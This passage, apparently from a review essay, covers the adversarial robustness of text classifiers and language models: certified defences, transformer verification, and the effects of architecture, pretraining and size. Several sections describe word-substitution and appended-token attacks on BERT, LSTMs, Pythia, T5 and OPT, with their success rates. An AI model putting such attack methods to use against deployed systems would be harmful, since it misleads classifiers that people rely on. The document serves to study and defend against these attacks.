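A high average over random substitutions therefore guarantees that even the worst one won't change the voting system's prediction, though a single run of BERT inside that system can still be wrong. On IMDB, the system based on BERT was certified correct on 87.35% of reviews. Ordinary BERT scored 91% on the same task and 20.1% after a TextFooler attack. A convolutional network with the same voting method reached 81.16%, about six points lower than BERT, but Ye and colleagues did not test an LSTM.

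Random replacement can lower accuracy on ordinary reviews. With sets of up to 20 replacements per word, the convolutional system scored 88.47% on ordinary reviews but was certified on only 65.58%. With up to 100, it scored 88.09% and was certified on 81.16%. With up to 1,000, the replacements obscured the text so much that ordinary accuracy fell to 67.54%. The method did much worse on Amazon reviews, where the convolutional system was certified on 24.92%. The proof covers only the synonyms on the list, not rewritten sentences.

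Other researchers have worked on proofs for a transformer itself. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first such method. The main difficulty is that attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the altered words. If *x* lies between l_x and u_x, and *y* between l_y and u_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

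xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

The right-hand side is a plane, which is easy to carry through the next layer, and a similar step gives an upper bound. But the plane touches the true surface only along two edges, and the gaps elsewhere add up over the layers. If the total gap grows too large, the method can't certify a text even when no harmful change exists.

In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) used a faster form of approximation and were the first to certify transformers on long texts in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. They estimated that checking the same combinations one by one would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

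Two papers tighten the limits on the products in attention. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mixes Shi and colleagues' plane with a second one that touches the surface along the opposite edges, and adjusts the mixture for each text. This approach verified 85% of the cases that existing methods could not. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the same two planes differently. Its method improved precision on most of 1,400 tasks, using sentiment models that included TinyBERT, a much smaller relative of BERT. Liu and colleagues still describe the field as at "a very early stage", and Huang and colleagues note that exact methods don't yet scale to transformers the size of BERT.

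Researchers have applied the voting approach to larger models because it needs only the model's answers. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models and opens with an example in which swapping in a single synonym reverses the model's judgment of a text's sentiment.

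## How much of the gain came from pretraining

BERT differs from an LSTM in architecture, size and pretraining, so comparing the two can't show which of these made BERT more robust. Two studies from 2019 and 2020 also tested a transformer without pretraining, and their results differed. In attacks on sentiment models, the architecture accounted for more than half of BERT's advantage. On an entailment test designed so that a common shortcut fails, a transformer without pretraining did no better than an LSTM, so all of the gain came with pretraining.

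### Attacking BERT with and without pretraining

*On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* (Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) compared three classifiers of Yelp reviews: a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer, a pretrained BERT fine-tuned on the task, and a three-layer BERT trained from random weights on the task's examples alone. On unaltered reviews, the LSTM scored 90.7%, the pretrained BERT 93.7% and the three-layer BERT 87.3%. The researchers then picked 100 reviews that all three models classified correctly and tried to change each prediction by replacing a single word.

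They chose the word to replace and its replacement in several ways. The synonym-list attack tries listed synonyms for each word in the review, as in the work of Alzantot and colleagues. The attention attacks target the word the model gives the most or least attention. The constrained greedy attack finds the word that affects the prediction most, then searches the whole vocabulary for a replacement that changes the label but moves the model's vector for the sentence as little as possible.

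The table gives the success rates. The last two columns show each model's rate subtracted from the previous model's, in percentage points. These differences roughly estimate how much protection came from the architecture and how much from pretraining.

| Attack | LSTM | Three-layer BERT, no pretraining | BERT | Architecture | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
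| Synonym list | 27% | 15% | 6% | 12 | 9 |
| Word with most attention | 62% | 35% | 17% | 27 | 18 |
| Word with least attention | 16% | 32% | 11% | −16 | 21 |
| Constrained greedy | 78% | 53% | 50% | 25 | 3 |

By this arithmetic, architecture accounts for 57% of BERT's advantage against the synonym list and 89% against the constrained greedy attack. Greater accuracy can't explain architecture's share, because the three-layer BERT was less accurate than the LSTM on ordinary reviews. But architecture doesn't help against every attack. When the attack replaced the word that received the least attention, the three-layer BERT was twice as easy to fool as the LSTM.

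The split is also imprecise. With only 100 reviews, the margin of error is about 11 points for the synonym list's 12-point difference and about 8 for its 9-point difference, so either could be close to zero. Only the larger differences, such as the 25 points for the constrained greedy attack, are clearly more than chance. The "pretraining" column also includes the effect of model size, since the full BERT has at least four times as many layers as the version without pretraining. Hsieh and colleagues didn't test a pretrained LSTM such as ELMo, so pretraining might have protected an LSTM more or less than the transformer.

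A worse problem with the constrained greedy result is that many of the altered reviews had lost their meaning. One read "The desserts here are absolutely great soluble !" Crowd workers who labelled the altered texts recovered the true label for 52.1% of those made to fool the LSTM and 68.8% of those made to fool BERT, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

How much this matters depends on what happened to the texts that people got wrong. Suppose each altered text either clearly kept its label or clearly reversed it. The attack then succeeded without changing the label on

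LSTM: 78% × 0.521 = 41% of reviews

BERT: 50% × 0.688 = 34% of reviews

and the gap shrinks from 28 points to about 6. Suppose instead that the bad texts were unintelligible and people guessed, so that they got half of these right by luck. Only 4% of the texts for the LSTM and 38% of those for BERT would then have kept a recognisable label, and the valid success rates would be 3% and 19%. BERT would be the easier model to fool. Hsieh and colleagues didn't report human labels for the three-layer BERT, so its 53% can't be corrected in the same way. The synonym list is closer to paraphrase and gives a more even split between architecture and pretraining, although they report no human check of those texts either.

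Their other experiments separate the causes less well. On MNLI, the synonym list fooled the LSTM on 63% of pairs and BERT on 56%, but the researchers left out the transformer without pretraining because its accuracy was too low. In translation, they compared an LSTM and a transformer, both trained to translate without general pretraining. One common typing error per sentence lowered the LSTM's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 25.1 to 13.4, and the transformer's from 34.9 to 26.0. The transformer kept about three quarters of its score, and the LSTM just over half. This is evidence that architecture affects robustness, though only to typing errors. The researchers trained the LSTM themselves but used an already trained transformer, so the two may also have learned from different data.

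### Why attention might limit the damage

Hsieh and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the transformer's advantage. In an attention layer, the score that decides how much word *i* draws on word *j* is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_j

where x_i and x_j are the words' vectors and W_Q and W_K are matrices that the network learns. If an attacker changes word *k* by an amount Δ, each other word has only one score that changes, and it changes by

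x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Δ

When the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, most are nearly at right angles to any given direction, so this number is usually small. Its expected size is at most C‖Δ‖/√d, where *d* is the number of dimensions in each vector and C depends on the two matrices. BERT Base has *d* = 768, so dividing by √d reduces the effect by a factor of about 28. In a simple recurrent network, by contrast, each output feeds into the next, so a changed word alters every output after it.

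The argument covers only the attention scores in one layer, but the changed word also passes its new content to every word that attends to it, and the researchers' plots show the change spreading through the sentence in BERT's later layers. The argument also treats the recurrent network as having no gates, whereas an LSTM can learn to ignore or forget a word. The researchers measured how far the internal vectors moved under attack, relative to their original size, and got 0.83 for the LSTM and 0.56 for BERT. But the BERT model they tested was pretrained, so the difference may not come from attention.

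Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, tested the effect of architecture directly. They used strings of zeros and ones, for which sensitivity has an exact definition:

sensitivity = Pr[the output changes when one random bit of a random string is flipped]

A function that depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even has a sensitivity of 1, because flipping any bit changes the answer. A function that depends on only one bit out of 20 has a sensitivity of 0.05. With large random weights, transformers were much less sensitive than LSTMs. With the smaller starting weights that developers normally use, both were insensitive and differed only slightly. When the researchers trained both kinds of network to memorise random labels, the transformers were again less sensitive.

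This advantage disappeared on real text. The researchers trained small transformers and LSTMs from random weights on film reviews, replaced each word in turn with ten random words from the vocabulary, and measured how much the predictions changed. The transformers were no less sensitive than the LSTMs. A pretrained RoBERTa was less sensitive and more accurate, but it was also far larger than the other networks. The random-word row in Hsieh and colleagues' table is consistent with this, since all three models changed their answers about 1% of the time. Architecture may therefore help against a search for the worst replacement but make little difference against a random one.

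Theoretical work on this bias has continued. *Trapped by simplicity* found that transformers learn some simple Boolean functions from noisy inputs more reliably than LSTMs do. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers favour functions of low sensitivity. However, its theory predicts that transformers cannot learn a function called FIRST, which they do learn at practical input lengths, so results proved for random weights may not apply to trained models.

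### The same network with and without pretraining

Tu and colleagues compared pretrained BERT Base with a model of the same architecture and size that started from random weights. They trained every model on MNLI for 20 passes over the data, averaged the results over five runs, and tested the models on HANS, a set of 30,000 entailment pairs. In MNLI, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise nearly always follows from it, so a model can learn to predict entailment from word overlap. HANS includes many pairs for which that prediction is wrong, such as the premise "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and the hypothesis "The manager saw the tourists".

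| Model | Pretrained | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (LSTM with attention) | No | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| BERT Base from random weights | No | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT Base | Yes | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT Large | Yes | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa Base | Yes | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa Large | Yes | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The two models without pretraining, ESIM and BERT from random weights, did no better on HANS than guessing, which gives about 50%. They scored about the same, so architecture made no measurable difference. Pretraining raised BERT Base's score by 12.6 points. This comparison is cleaner than the one on Yelp, but BERT from random weights was a weak entailment model. It may have failed on HANS partly because it had learned little of the task from MNLI alone.

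The gain from pretraining also depended on longer fine-tuning. An earlier study had reported only 53.8% on HANS for BERT Base, about four points above the version without pretraining. BERT's MNLI accuracy stopped improving after about three passes over the data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth, so stopping when MNLI accuracy levelled off would have missed much of the gain.

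### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu and colleagues traced the gain to a small number of training examples. In 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs, the shortcut fails because every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. These minority examples are so rare that a model can ignore them and still score well on MNLI. Tu and colleagues suspected that pretrained models were learning from them anyway.

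To test this, they removed increasing numbers of training pairs labelled "not entailed", starting with those whose two sentences shared the most words. HANS accuracy fell for all the models. Once 6.4% of the training data, or about 25,000 pairs, had been removed, most of the pretrained models scored near 50%, no better than those without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs left HANS accuracy unchanged, so the drop came from losing those particular examples, not from having less data. RoBERTa Large remained slightly more accurate than the others.

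BERT Base's results on the three kinds of HANS pair fit this account. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI use the premise's words in a different arrangement, and BERT Base got 75.8% of the HANS pairs of that kind right. It got only 59.1% and 52.7% right on the other two kinds, which have few counterexamples in MNLI.

On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, pretraining gave no clear benefit. BERT Base scored 36.1%, while the same model trained from random weights scored 40.6%. Tu and colleagues attribute this to having only 247 similar counterexamples in the training data and to the difficulty of the sentences, since pretrained models struggled to reach 90% even after training on nearly 12,000 PAWS pairs.

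Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, partly explain why pretraining helps a model learn from so few examples. They pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa Base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on data that two different rules explained equally well. In one task, every positive example contained an irregular past-tense verb and had each word capitalised. They tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, which showed which rule each model had learned.

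When all the training examples fitted both rules, only the public RoBERTa often followed the grammatical rule, and it still frequently followed the superficial one. The researchers then replaced a small share of the training data with counterexamples, which fitted only the grammatical rule. The model pretrained on 1 billion words generally switched to the grammatical rule when counterexamples made up 0.1% to 0.3% of the data. The models pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words needed 0.3% to 1%, and the one pretrained on 1 million never switched completely. In the title-case task, the public RoBERTa needed only ten counterexamples in 10,000 examples.

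The models with less pretraining could usually recognise the grammatical features. When the grammatical rule was the only one that worked, most of them learned it almost perfectly, but they didn't prefer it when a superficial rule also fitted. However, models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly at recognising adjectives and one type of sentence construction, and Warstadt and colleagues dropped several other features that their models had not learned to represent. One of these was the presence of opposites, as in "The little girl likes the big dog". Only the public RoBERTa could learn to spot them, and a billion words of pretraining weren't enough. Telling opposites apart matters a great deal for synonym swaps.

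These experiments don't completely isolate the effect of the amount of text, because the researchers used smaller networks for the smaller collections to prevent overfitting. The public RoBERTa's training text also included news and web pages, while the other models' text came only from Wikipedia and self-published books.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested the effect of shortcuts on much larger models. They trained Llama models with 3 billion to 70 billion weights on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a misleading pattern, such as correct answers that always included a date. More misleading examples lowered accuracy on some tasks but had little effect on others, and the results on model size were inconclusive. Even at 90%, one example in ten lacked the pattern, a far larger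 share than the 727 in MNLI, so the models may often have had enough of these examples to learn from.

### What this would predict for paraphrase

HANS doesn't contain paraphrases, so applying Tu and colleagues' explanation to rewording is an inference. Suppose most of the favourable reviews in a training set contain a word like "great" or "wonderful", and a few express praise in other ways, like "I'd see it again tomorrow". An LSTM could fail to learn from those few and lose almost no accuracy. If a pretrained model learns from them, it should be more accurate than the LSTM when a paraphrase removes "great".

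If this explanation is right, removing the unusual reviews from the training data should eliminate much of the pretrained model's advantage under paraphrase. The advantage should also be small for wording unlike anything in the training data, such as many of the odd phrases that synonym attacks produce. Running Tu and colleagues' removal experiment on a sentiment dataset and then measuring flip rates would test the first prediction directly.

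Pretraining could also help without counterexamples. If it gives "film" and "movie" nearly the same vector in context, swapping them hardly changes the input to later layers. In the text-to-SQL test, adding BERT helped twice as much on questions with synonyms as on the originals, even though most of the original questions used the database's exact names. That gain looks more like knowledge of synonyms than learning from counterexamples, though the few questions that didn't use the exact names could have provided some. The HANS pairs can't separate the two explanations, because they test how words are arranged and don't depend on recognising synonyms.

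### Size, distillation and data

Results from 2020 differ on whether larger models generalize better. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller generalization gaps. For example, BERT Large lost 5.3 points from SST-2 to IMDb, and BERT Base lost 4.4. On HANS, however, BERT Large scored 8.9 points higher than BERT Base, and RoBERTa Large scored 3.0 points higher than RoBERTa Base. On MNLI, each larger model's advantage was less than two points.

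The two results can both be right. HANS tests one shortcut that has a few counterexamples in the training data, and larger models seem to learn more from them. Film reviews from a new source differ in length, style and vocabulary, and extra size may not help a model trained on single sentences to handle whole paragraphs. Paraphrase could resemble either case, depending on whether the rewording disrupts a shortcut that has counterexamples in the training data.

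Hendrycks and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one, can reduce robustness. DistilBERT did worse on new sources than its accuracy on familiar text suggested. Shrinking BERT this way therefore made it less robust, even though enlarging it had not helped. A company that tests a compressed model only on familiar text could miss this loss.

They credit more varied pretraining data with making RoBERTa more robust than BERT Large. On HANS, RoBERTa Large beat BERT Large by 5.7 points, and RoBERTa Base beat BERT Base by 11.6. But RoBERTa was also trained differently, which accounted for most of its improvement on MNLI, so neither study shows that the data made it more robust. Warstadt and colleagues' models are better evidence that more pretraining text helps, since they all used the RoBERTa method.

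How much a model gains from pretraining depends on how much of the model is pretrained, as well as on the amount of text. GloVe's vectors were trained on about 280 times as much text as BERT, but an LSTM that uses them has only its word vectors pretrained, whereas all of BERT's layers are pretrained.

### Attacks on larger models

From 2024 onwards, researchers tested whether much larger pretrained models were more robust. These studies did not include models without pretraining, so they measure only the effect of extra size.

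In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models, which range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and were all trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens. Comparing these models isolates the effect of size far better than comparing BERT with RoBERTa. The researchers fine-tuned the models as classifiers and attacked them by adding ten tokens, chosen using the model's weights, to the end of each text. On IMDB, the attack fooled the smallest model nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, though, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to judge which of two words was longer.

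Training on attacked examples improved robustness more reliably than increasing model size did. Each round added 200 new examples, and after five rounds the attacks' success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power. A thousand well-chosen examples therefore improved robustness more than a large increase in size, which is consistent with Tu and colleagues' findings on counterexamples. But the tokens added by the attacks were usually gibberish, so these results are about robustness to attacks in general, not to paraphrase.

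In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced words with near-synonyms, a method closer to the tests on BERT. They fine-tuned several sizes of T5 and OPT, two families of pretrained transformers, and used the models' weights to choose the most damaging replacements. The table gives the attack success rate for the smallest and largest models in each family. MRPC is a paraphrase-detection task.

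| Task | T5, 60 million | T5, 11 billion | OPT, 125 million | OPT, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 84.9% | 66.0% | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| SST-2 | 73.0% | 76.7% | 15.9% | 18.5% |
| MRPC | 95.9% | 92.0% | 21.8% | 11.6% |

Size helped on IMDB, but on SST-2 the largest model in each family was slightly easier to fool than the smallest. The middle sizes don't follow a steady trend either. T5 with 770 million weights was the easiest in its family to fool on SST-2, at 94.0%, and the hardest on MRPC, at 77.7%. The differences between families were much larger than the effect of size. The smallest OPT model was harder to fool than a T5 model with almost 90 times as many weights. But the families differ in architecture, pretraining text and training method, so this comparison has the same problem as the one between BERT and the LSTM. The attack also filtered synonyms by the similarity of their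 word vectors, which lets through many words with the wrong sense.

### Rewordings of questions for larger models

Fixed rewordings give similarly mixed results. *FLUKE* (2025) altered school mathematics problems in 11 ways and tested Llama 3.1 in three sizes. Its average unrobustness score across the 11 changes was 10.4% for the model with 8 billion weights, 3.8% for 70 billion and 5.4% for 405 billion. Changing sentences between active and passive gave 11%, 2% and 6%. Robustness thus improved up to 70 billion weights and was slightly worse at 405 billion. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and judge whether it has carried out an instruction. In both model families where it compared sizes, larger models tended to switch between success and failure verdicts more often when the instruction was paraphrased.

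*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, found that the effect of model size differed between question sets. The study used a language model to replace words with synonyms in three sets of questions, then tested 23 models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 points, and larger models lost more, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and points lost. On SQuAD and a set of clinical questions, larger models tended to lose less, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67.

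The MMLU result is mostly due to small models having little to lose. A model that guesses among four answers scores 25%, and rewording can't lower that. Llama with 1 billion weights scored 25.7% and lost 0.9 points. A fairer measure divides the points lost by the model's margin over guessing:

share lost = drop ÷ (original score − 25)

| Model | Original score | Drop with synonyms | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
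| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

On this measure, size made almost no difference within the Gemma family and helped somewhat in the other two. Some of the remaining loss may come from the paraphrasing rather than the models. In the example that Kostić and colleagues print, "Hierarchy of needs" is the correct answer to a question about which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea about motives. The synonym program changed it to "Ladder of necessities", which means roughly the same thing but is no longer the name of Maslow's theory.
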